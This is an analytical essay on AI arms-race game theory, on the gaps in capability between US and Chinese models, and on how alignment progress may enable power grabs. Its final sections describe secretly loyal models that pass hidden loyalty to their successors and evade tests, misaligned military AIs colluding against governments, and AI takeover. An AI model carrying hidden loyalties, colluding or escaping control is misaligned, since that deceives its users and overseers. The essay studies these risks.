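Two rivals might both fear disaster more than defeat, and know this about each other, but still be afraid to slow down first. A small example with invented numbers shows when that fear is justified. Each rival must decide whether to race or hold back. As before, each values its own safe success at 1, the other's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

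- **Both hold back.** There is no disaster and each has an even chance of succeeding first, so each can expect 1 − e/2.
- **One races.** It causes a disaster with probability p and otherwise wins. The racer can expect 1 − p, and the player that held back can expect (1 − p)(1 − e).
- **Both race.** There is a disaster with probability q. If they avoid it, each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect (1 − q)(1 − e/2).

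Different values of e, p and q turn this into quite different games.

| Game | e | p | q | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Trust dilemma | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Restraint is always better | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Pure contest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

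In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the rival does. A player who races gets 0.90 instead of 0.70 if the rival holds back, and 0.56 instead of 0.36 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 0.56 each, although they would each get 0.70 if both held back. They share a real danger, but neither can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless something stops the other from breaking it.

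In the trust dilemma, the enmity is the same but the technology is more dangerous. Racing against a player that holds back now yields 0.60, less than the 0.70 from mutual restraint, so neither player wants to cheat. But if one expects the other to race, it will race too, because 0.35 is better than 0.24. The players need assurance, and a promise that each can check might be enough.

With an enmity of 0.2, each player does better by holding back even if the other races, so no agreement is necessary. Each would rather lose to a careful rival than raise the chance of disaster from 40% to 50% by racing too. In the pure contest there is no shared danger, and the two payoffs always add up to 1, so one player can gain only what the other loses.

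The prisoner's dilemma differs from the trust dilemma in whether a player gains by racing against a rival that holds back. It gains when the chance of disaster, p, is below e/2, where e is the level of enmity. At an enmity of 0.6, a player will exploit its rival's restraint if the chance of disaster is below 30%. At an enmity of 1 the threshold is 50%, which is the gamble that Kaufman thought some people would happily take. A player that believes AI might well destroy the world may therefore still prefer to race, unless it also thinks defeat would be tolerable.

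In the example's trust dilemma, holding back is the better choice if a player thinks its rival is at least 52% likely to do the same. This threshold is lower when the technology is more dangerous. If the chance of disaster rises to 50% when one player races and 60% when both do, the threshold falls to 29%.

People tend to overlook another possibility. Suppose one careful racer would be fairly safe but two would push each other into recklessness, so that p is 0.1 and q is 0.6. With an enmity of 0.6, racing alone is worth 0.90 and mutual restraint 0.70. Once a rival is racing, though, joining in is worth 0.28 and holding back 0.36. Each player wants to be the one that races, but would hold back if it were sure the other would race. They are in the same position as the two drivers at the crossing, and each is tempted to start racing early and openly so that the other stops.

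### Is AI an arms race?

The American government's 2025 AI Action Plan states that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". A year earlier, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. People who think this way see AI as a prisoner's dilemma at best and close to a pure contest at worst. They could be right if defeat would be very bad and the chance of disaster is less than half of e.

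Critics answer that these two conditions rarely hold together. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that electricity and cars made some inventors rich but hardly changed the balance of power between countries, and every developed country now has both. Most military technology works the same way. When America invented the stealth bomber, its enemies had slightly worse planes. Nuclear weapons were an exception, because America's enemies had nothing comparable. In the essay's view, AI will resemble nuclear weapons only if it can improve itself so fast that a country six months behind is hopelessly outclassed. But then nobody would have time to correct the AI's faults between versions, so the chance of disaster would be very high. If AI develops slowly enough to be safe, a country that comes second can catch up.

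Katzke and Futerman apply the same thought to superintelligence. They grant that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this is why racing to build it is dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival that saw the advantage coming might attack the project before it was complete. The rival would have more reason to attack if espionage were hard, because if it were easy the rival could keep up by stealing the research. AI that could overwhelm the world's armies could also overwhelm its owner's. And if the project succeeded, whoever controlled the AI could stage a coup at home, so winning the race could end the democracy that the United States was trying to defend.

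They conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma. In their illustration, a state's payoff is 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone, so it should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore believe that inspectors would not have to catch every violation.

Katzke and Futerman's conclusion is stronger than their evidence, because they take no position on how likely loss of control is. They say both states will prefer not to build superintelligence if there is a non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political breakdown, whereas in the example above the chance has to exceed e/2. The thresholds differ because the example assumes that even under mutual restraint someone eventually wins, and it could be the rival. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want security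 more than supremacy, so both get what they want if neither ever builds a superintelligence. Mutual restraint is then worth 1, and any chance of disaster makes it better than racing alone. Which threshold applies depends on whether a government would see an agreement as a lasting peace or as a slower race. A government that expects a slower race will want to know who is likely to win.

*Against racing to AGI* reaches a more modest result. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 for holding back alone. Because a race would make war and loss of control more likely, the paper then lowers the value of both countries racing from 2 to 1. This makes the race worse for both, but it is still a prisoner's dilemma, since racing remains the better choice whatever the rival does. The game changes when the paper lowers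 the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning might not bring domination. Now a country whose rival holds back gains nothing by racing. It loses nothing either, so the argument only just succeeds, and a government slightly more confident of dominating its rival would be back in the prisoner's dilemma. But the numbers don't account for the possibility that extinction is much worse than a rival's domination, which would strengthen the case against racing.

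The paper does not say whether a country should race if its rival is certain to, because it argues that no rival is certain to. In July 2025 it argued that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving away models that a country at war would have kept secret. It cites a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no good evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. It also warns that talk of a race might start one by persuading the other side that it has to join. Now that an American president says that whoever wins AI wins, that warning holds up better than the claim that no race was under way.

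Grace would object that what presidents say doesn't settle the question. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) distinguishes between people who are racing and a situation that rewards racing. People may race as hard as they can when the incentives don't reward it, and then they are making a mistake. Grace compares the builders of AI to cities that are each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can. The horses could be full of treasure or enemy soldiers, and seeing the neighbours pull harder is no reason to want the biggest horse.

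The distinction matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing risks on everyone else and to dismiss cooperation as hopeless. But the Trojan horse analogy doesn't fully settle whether a city should leave its own horse outside. If a neighbour's horse holds treasure, the city could soon face a much richer enemy, and if it holds soldiers who will go on to conquer every city, keeping the gates shut offers little protection. Whether the city should pull its horse in depends on the odds of treasure or soldiers, and on how much one more horse adds to the danger.

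Grace had listed most of these considerations in a 2023 essay for Time, including how much safety a slower pace adds, how bad it is to come second, and how much the danger grows when another party speeds up. The essay compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully, but one of them worries that Bob is about to sprint and decides to sprint first, believing that Bob would be clumsier. This is a trust dilemma if sprinting is worthwhile only when Bob sprints, but if a second runner would break the ice, it makes sense to stand still even while Bob runs.

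In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky argued that many people wrongly believe AI companies all wish they could slow down and race only because the others do. He said that some of them do not believe in the risks, and others might accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business of all time. He thought these companies would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. He expected progress to slow only slightly even if everyone with serious worries left the industry.

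The two-player example can represent this if the players hold different beliefs. Suppose both have an enmity of 0.6. The worried player thinks p is 0.4 and q is 0.5, as in the trust dilemma. The confident player thinks they are 0.05 and 0.1, so it expects 0.95 from racing alone and only 0.70 from mutual restraint. If its rival races, it still prefers to race, by 0.63 to 0.38. It will therefore race whatever its rival does. The worried player will then race too, because it expects 0.35 from racing and only 0.24 from holding back. Assurances don't help here, because the confident player isn't racing out of fear. To prevent the race, someone has to change the confident player's mind or impose a rule on both players.

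Karnofsky also thinks that a careful company makes the race safer by joining it, because it can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy. If so, q would be lower than p, and a worried player would have a reason to race even if it didn't mind losing. This conclusion is convenient for Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and 80,000 Hours discloses the financial stake. It could still be true, but that depends on how much Anthropic speeds up everyone else, which is what its critics worry about.

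The events of 2026 only partly fit Karnofsky's account. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Altman and Musk agreed with it instead of celebrating that a rival had lost its nerve. But Anthropic had not dropped out, and a company gives up much less by calling for everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone. Trump and Huang are closer to the people Karnofsky had in mind. Karnofsky said that getting the risk really low would require governments to make everyone follow the same rules, and he did not conclude that racing was a good way to handle the technology.

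Whether AI is an arms race can also depend on whose preferences are considered. Grace pointed out in Time that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while the companies' researchers and investors may care a great deal. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if one company races and 30% if both do. Founders with an enmity of 0.9 are in a prisoner's dilemma and will race. Members of the public, whose enmity towards the other company might be 0.1, would want their favourite to hold back even if its rival raced. The founders could be telling the truth when they say they have no choice, but Grace thinks everyone else should be wary of letting them decide.

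## How rivalry and information change the safety of a race

In the games above, a player could only race or hold back. Most developers can also stay in the race and decide how careful to be. Armstrong and colleagues, who devised the enmity scale, built their 2013 model around that choice. The model can be solved by hand, and its result about secrecy is unexpected.

### Trading safety for speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is its skill at building AI. It is random, with every value from 0 to a maximum, μ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions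 make no difference because their systems never run.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, two teams' capabilities differ by more than 3 on average, so cutting corners rarely changes who wins. If μ is 0.1, even the least capable team can beat the most capable one by cutting enough corners.

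Suppose two teams are racing with μ = 1 and an enmity, e, of 1, so that each finds its rival's success as bad as a disaster. Neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both take every precaution, each has an even chance of winning and an expected utility of 0.50. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 60%. One in ten of its wins would be a disaster, but its expected utility still rises to 0.54. The rival has the same reason to lower its safety level. Once both are at 0.9, their chances are even again and each has an expected utility of 0.45. Each can then gain by lowering its safety level a little more.

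They stop at a Nash equilibrium, where neither team can gain by changing only its own safety level. To find it, compare what a team gains and loses from one more small cut, ε:

- **Gain.** The team now wins the races it would have lost by less than ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. The AI works with probability s whoever builds it, and a working AI is worth e more to the team that owns it, so the gain is ε × s × e/μ.
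- **Loss.** The team wins one race in n anyway, and its AI is now ε more likely to fail when it does, so the loss is ε/n.

The two are equal when s = μ/(en). If that comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the safety level is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team still wins half the time, as it would have if both had been fully careful, so their corner-cutting adds danger without improving either team's chance of winning.

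With e = 0.5, the safety level is 1 and the chance of disaster is zero. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would lower its expected payoff from 0.75 to 0.74, because losing to a careful rival is no longer so bad. But this result is fragile, because an enmity of 0.5 is at the edge of the safe range. Increasing enmity to 0.6 raises the chance of disaster to 17%, and adding a third team while keeping enmity at 0.5 raises it to 33%.

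### What the teams know

In one version of the model, a team does not know its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when research groups knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. They also solved the model for teams that know more.

Suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. A strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway. A weak team will probably lose unless it takes risks, and it rarely suffers from its own recklessness because it rarely wins.

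With two teams, a team of capability x beats its rival with probability x/μ, so its expected loss from cutting safety by a small amount ε is ε × x/μ. The cut also lets it overtake rivals slightly more capable than itself. If stronger teams spend some of their extra capability on safety, scores rise more slowly than capability, so a team that cuts safety by ε overtakes more rivals. The gain is ε × s × e/((1 − s′)μ), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Gain and loss are equal when s × e = x(1 − s′), which gives s = x/(1 + e). For n teams, s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), again with a ceiling of 1.

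The winner's capability averages 2/3, because it is the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1. At e = 1, the winner's safety level is half its capability, or 1/3 on average, and the chance of disaster is 67%. At e = 0.5, the winner's safety level averages 4/9, and the chance of disaster is 56%. Both chances are higher than when the teams knew nothing. At e = 1, even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of only 1/2, which is what every team chose when they knew nothing.

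When every team knows the others' capabilities, safety depends on the capability gap, Δ, between the two best teams. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can win by setting its own just under s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then just under s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. These payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, where undercutting stops being worthwhile, so the leader lowers its safety only to that level.

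For example, with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader settles at a safety level of 0.4. To win, the second team would have to lower its own safety level below 0.2, which would give it no better a payoff than the 0.2 it gets by letting the leader win. A leader takes every precaution only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are 1/3 apart on average, so at e = 1 the winner's safety level again averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 67%. At e = 0.5, a quarter of races have a gap Δ of at least 0.5 and are safe. In the others the chance of disaster is 1 − 2Δ, and the average over all races is 42%.

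The formulas also cover larger fields. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer in every column. This is the model's most robust result, and it gives rivals a selfish reason to become less hostile, because hostility makes them less safe without improving their average chance of winning. Going from two teams to five makes the race more dangerous in every column. Similarly, in a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry into more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. In the older model,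 however, more teams can make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a crowded field.

Openness about capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. Teams are more dangerous when they know their own capability, but a developer can hardly avoid finding out how good its own systems are, so the practical choice is whether to tell rivals. At e = 0.5, telling them lowers the chance of disaster from 56% to 42%, and at e = 1 it makes no difference. If skill matters more, telling them can do harm. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 4, the chance of disaster is 8% when each team knows only its own capability and 23% when they know each other's as well. Under secrecy, the winner is reckless only if both teams happen to be weak, which is unusual, but when capabilities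 are known, two strong teams will also cut corners if they see that they are close.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or e for AI and the model assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit.

### Luck and decisiveness

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. In real research, a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, as before, and its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where lead is its lead in performance. The parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning.

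At m = 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning, whatever anyone does. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and more than 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the race approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues described.

Racers are more careful when luck matters more, because cutting corners then improves their odds less. The effect is easiest to see when two states know they are exactly level. In the model, their safety level is then 2/(m × e), capped at 1, where m is decisiveness and e is enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, both take every precaution as long as m is no more than 4. The safety level falls to 0.4 at m = 10 and to 0.1 at m = 40. Because decisiveness and enmity are multiplied, a highly decisive race can be dangerous even between states that do not dislike each other much.

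Decisiveness also affects whether openness about capabilities makes a race safer. States relax when they learn they are far apart, since the laggard cannot catch up and the leader need not worry, but if they learn they are close, they cut corners to get ahead. In a simulation with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness made the race safer when m was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above 6. When luck plays a large part, even close rivals gain little from cutting corners, so the calming effect is stronger.

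The number 6 depends on the other two values, so it should not be applied to AI. In this example, openness seems to do harm only in a middle range of decisiveness. If decisiveness is unlimited, the 2013 formulas apply, and with the same e and μ they give a 49% chance of disaster whether or not the states know each other's capabilities.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War examples. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted without proof that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States rushed to build long-range missiles of its own. By 1961, when the United States learned that the estimate was wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information about capabilities might have prevented that rush.

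The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 showed the United States, which was close behind, what the Soviets could do. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, but he now gave it priority, and the United States launched a satellite in January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, built its nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not race to match them.

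These cases make the two effects plausible but do little to test them. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose the cases as illustrations and did not measure how likely an accident was in any of them. And much of the American missile programme involved making more of a weapon that already worked, whereas the model is about being first to build a new one.

The atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody knew how much an extra year of effort would help, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much better what a bomb required and how long it would take. By 1944 the United States was spending 0.4% of its GDP on the project, and it went ahead with the first test despite fears that it might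 ignite the atmosphere. Information about capability that would have been harmless in 1939 could have made the race much more reckless by 1942.

Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore favour disclosure while a technology is new and its progress uncertain. In 2023 they warned against hype about AI, citing experts who thought human-level systems were decades away. That description no longer fits AI well. If progress has since become faster and more predictable, their model supports openness about capabilities less than it did in 2023.

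A wide gap does not always make a race safer either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. It finds that a moderately hostile state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But when enmity is high, a larger gap brings more risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this work. A state that regards defeat as nearly as bad as disaster has little to lose by deploying early, and proof that it is far behind may convince it that it has no other way to win.

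### When the loser's system is dangerous too

The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. This assumption would make sense if the winner immediately took control of everything and shut its rivals down. But developers test and run their systems during the race, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when no one had won the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by treating the overall chance of avoiding disaster as a weighted average of the two safety levels. The winner's level has weight γ, between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's has weight 1 − γ. Only the winner's level matters when γ = 1, while both matter equally when γ = 0.5.

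Spreading the danger like this makes both sides less careful, because a state's precautions slow only itself while its rival gets part of the benefit. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, and the better performer always wins, the safety level is μ(γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e))/(2e). With μ = 1, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75% at e = 1, and from zero to 25% at e = 0.5.

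The loser is also likely to be the weaker and more reckless state, which adds to the danger when states know their own capabilities. A leader therefore can't make the race safe just by taking every precaution itself, and it has a direct interest in how carefully its rival behaves.

### Races in which rivals can respond

In both models, each side chooses its safety level once. But AI companies watch each other for years and can speed up or slow down in response, so information can also encourage restraint. A company may be willing to hold back if it will quickly find out when its rival stops doing so.

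*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written after Amodei called for AI companies to pace the frontier, models a race between two companies. At every moment, each company chooses how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, slower than full speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits.

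The companies race if the danger is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they pace themselves without any government making them. At intermediate levels of danger, they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do, as in a trust dilemma. Faster progress on safety favours pacing, because companies that stay within safe limits then give up less growth.

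A simple case shows how much danger the companies might tolerate. Suppose that profits grow by 20% a year if both race, that safety knowledge advances at half the companies' top speed, and that the yearly chance of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. If the companies start level with each other and with safety, both do better by pacing than by racing only if that chance is at least about 10% a year. The figure is high because the companies in the model care only about their profits and treat human extinction as no worse than bankruptcy. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies that also cared about the harm to society would find it easier to hold back.

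Pacing also requires the leader to give up some of its lead. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, a company that falls behind always goes at full speed, while the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. A government that wants its companies to slow down and keep their whole lead would not get both in this equilibrium.

AI companies use new systems internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when a rival sees new capabilities only after a delay. In their model, a longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive and pacing harder to sustain. This is consistent with the earlier warnings about openness. Showing a rival that it is close behind can make a race more reckless if neither side has any hope of restraint, but if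 they are trying to restrain each other, each needs to see what the other is doing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result, that the prospect of even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. The catastrophe harms every player equally, so it cancels out when each compares deploying now with waiting. That holds only if the chance of catastrophe is the same whether or not a particular player waits. A country might assume this if it were sure that an equally careless rival would deploy in its place. In the other models, a player's own caution makes catastrophe less likely, so the danger doesn't cancel out. Governments that say "if we don't, they will" are assuming that their restraint wouldn't reduce the danger, and whether that is true depends on what their rivals would do.

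Experiments offer a little evidence about how players behave. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development always earns more in the current round and helps a company win the final prize, but it builds up a risk that the winner will suffer a setback. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates the outcome when each player must be either always safe or always unsafe. Both choose to be unsafe if the maximum setback risk is below about 52%, and safe if it is above about 92%. Between those levels, either choice can persist if both players make it.

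Players in the experiment turned to unsafe development when they fell behind, which fits the weak teams' reasons for gambling in the 2013 model. But the setback in this game affects only the winner, so a losing player isn't harmed by a rival's unsafe development. The experiment is therefore better evidence about competition than about a shared danger.

The models omit several things that could change their results. They have no spies, so a laggard cannot catch up by stealing the leader's work. Their players agree about how dangerous a given amount of corner-cutting is, while actual governments and companies do not. They leave out the public, which bears the risk without a share of the prize. The models also differ widely in how they treat safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gains safety only by giving up some of its own speed, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, safety arrives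 at a fixed rate regardless of how much the companies spend on it.

### How close are American and Chinese models?

If closeness affects how reckless a race becomes, it helps to know how close the leading countries are. Most public measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between them is a rough measure of the American lead.

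*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of open models as the time since a public closed model first reached the best open model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier. A single reading can mislead because the measured lag grows by a day every day until another open model does better, even though the current best model has not become worse.

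Other measurements give longer gaps:

- Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026.
- In hacking skills, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind, as Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports.
- The UK's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older Chinese models on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
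- *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests.

An estimate of three to seven months would cover most of these, but the race models measure a lead relative to the time a team could save by skipping precautions. In the 2013 model, a lead of 1 equals the gain from dropping every precaution. If dropping them all would save six months, a three-month lead is 0.5. In a fully decisive race in which both sides know the gap, the leader would then take every precaution at an enmity of 0.5 and choose a safety level of 0.5 at an enmity of 1. If dropping them would save a year, the same three months is a lead of 0.25, and the two safety levels fall to 0.5 and 0.25. Nobody has a good estimate of how much time dropping precautions would save, so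 the measured gap alone can't show whether the United States has enough of a lead to be careful.

Model scores also don't measure how many copies of a system a country can run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The American lead is larger than the scores suggest if winning depends on running huge numbers of agents, but it may be smaller if winning depends on a few ideas that a rival can copy.

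American companies are much closer to one another in capability than they are to China's. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In the 2013 model, two teams that know they are level take no precautions, even if their enmity is very small. Anthropic and OpenAI do take precautions, so the model underestimates their caution. Luck could account for the difference, since a tie is much less dangerous when a small lead doesn't guarantee victory. Laws, customers and the companies' own scruples, which the model omits, could also account for it.

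All these scores describe models that outsiders can test, but Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A government that relies on the public figures could think its rival is three months behind when the two are level, or that they are level when the rival is six months behind. Underestimating the rival would hide a close race, which might keep both sides calmer for a while. Overestimating it could set off the kind of rush that followed Khrushchev's boast. Either mistake is a problem for two governments trying to coordinate their pace, because the capabilities they most need to check are the ones neither has released.

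## How solving one problem can worsen the other

A winner could do terrible things with an AI that obeys, and the measures that prevent unsafe AI from causing a disaster can also decide who wins. The race models don't cover what the winner does afterwards, because they end when somebody wins. In these models, if the winner's AI is safe, there is no disaster, and the only other thing that matters is how much the losers mind losing.

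Work on one problem can make the other worse. Rivals for power gain by moving fast, which makes loss of control more likely. Progress on intent alignment makes AI more useful to whoever controls it, including a would-be dictator. Safety measures also shift power directly, because they help some companies and countries and hold back others.

### How a contest for power raises the shared risk

A researcher quoted in Fortune's (2026) report on a resignation from Anthropic said that nobody has a reliable way to align the systems AI companies are building, and that the companies keep building them because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. This fear is hard to dispel because every company can consider itself the responsible one and hurry for that reason.

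Rivalry also pushes people to rely on AI for protection. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need it to find and patch security holes before an attacker's AI finds them. Cotra expects that every country's military will eventually depend on AI for protection against other countries' AI. If the American and Chinese systems were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even with different goals.

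That alliance is speculative, since two misaligned systems would also have trouble bargaining with each other. But an army's dependence on AI is dangerous even without such an alliance. An AI that runs an army already has the weapons that one escaping from a laboratory would still have to acquire. And a general who suspects a fault in the army's AI can't easily switch it off while the enemy's is still running.

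### Obedient AI is a bigger prize

An AI that nobody can control is a poor tool for conquest. A dictator has as much reason to fear it as anyone else, and this fear is one of the few things that might hold an ambitious government back. Intent alignment reduces that fear. If it raises the winner's chance of having an obedient AI from 50% to 90%, the expected value of winning rises by 80%.

Better alignment techniques can also end mutual restraint. In the earlier trust dilemma, two players who trusted each other both held back, because mutual restraint was worth 0.70 to each and racing alone was worth 0.60. Suppose better techniques cut the chance of disaster from 40% to 25% if one player races, and from 50% to 40% if both do. Racing alone is now worth 0.75, so each player will race whatever the other does. They end up with a 40% chance of disaster and a payoff of 0.42 each, even though the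 techniques worked as intended.

If the players had distrusted each other and already been racing, the same techniques would have cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 40%. That is probably closer to the current situation, since AI companies have no truce to break. Techniques good enough to bring the chance of disaster close to zero would help in either case, but they would leave the players in a nearly pure contest for power.

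### How a small group could seize power

In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how AI could help a few people stage a coup, in work for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They focused mainly on three mechanisms, all of which require AI that does what the plotters want.

A small group with enough AI could do without the people whose cooperation rulers now need. A coup needs soldiers who will follow orders and officials who will keep the country running, and any of them can refuse. Hadshar told Qureshi, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours in December 2025, that running Amazon or invading a country also takes the cooperation of many people, which limits how outrageous a project can be. With AI, a head of state could fill the army with systems that are personally loyal, then cancel elections. AI could also replace the journalists,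 judges and civil servants who normally stand in the way. A government could do all this openly at first, by presenting each step as modernisation.

The head of an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve its users. The government might then buy the model and use it in the army or the civil service. Because companies use their models to help build new ones, the model could pass its loyalty on to its successors. Tests might not detect the loyalty if the model behaved normally until it had a chance to act on it.

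A model secretly loyal to a plotter would look to everyone else much like one that had developed aims of its own, even though it is intent-aligned with the plotter. Researchers who learn to find hidden aims in a model may therefore also find hidden loyalties, so this is one place where work on loss of control helps against power concentration.

**Exclusive access.** The people who run the leading AI project may have abilities in hacking, military planning and weapons design that nobody else has, and outsiders may not yet know about them. With enough computers, they could run millions of copies of their AI. Close rivals offer some protection, but if AI started to improve itself quickly, even a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap.

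Hadshar also worries about a slower process without a coup. If AI does all the valuable work, people can no longer threaten to strike, and governments can fund themselves with revenue from the AI industry instead of taxes. Hadshar compares this to autocracies that are funded by oil and have little need to please their citizens. Elections might continue, with parties using biased AI systems to select candidates who suit the companies running them. Voters would choose whoever offered the best handouts, while a few oligarchs decided foreign policy.

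Almost everyone would lose from an extreme concentration of power, including many people who are powerful today, so it is a shared-interest risk for everyone outside the small group in control. Hadshar gives reasons why they might still fail to stop it. It could happen too fast for institutions to respond. People might mistake it for ordinary corruption or be distracted by a war, and some of the elite might become so rich that they stopped objecting. But Hadshar said she would not be very worried about it if AI got no more capable than it was in late 2025, because people would still have labour to withhold.

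### Could a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

If intent alignment makes a human takeover easier and an AI takeover harder, it matters which would be worse. Most people who worry about AI assume an AI takeover would be worse. In 2025, Davidson raised the possibility that a human takeover would be. Developers train AI systems to be considerate, and current ones often behave better than people do, so a system that seized power might keep some of those habits. People who seize power tend to be unusually ruthless. Some dictators enjoy cruelty or revenge, which an AI has no obvious reason to want. With AI guards that never turn on their master, such a dictator's regime might also last much longer than the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century.

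One reply is that an AI that seizes power is not typical either. It has acted against the wishes of the people who trained it, so their training must have failed, and the good behavior of today's chatbots is weak evidence of how it would rule. It might have no use for humans at all, whereas even a vicious dictator usually has family and friends and wants people to rule.

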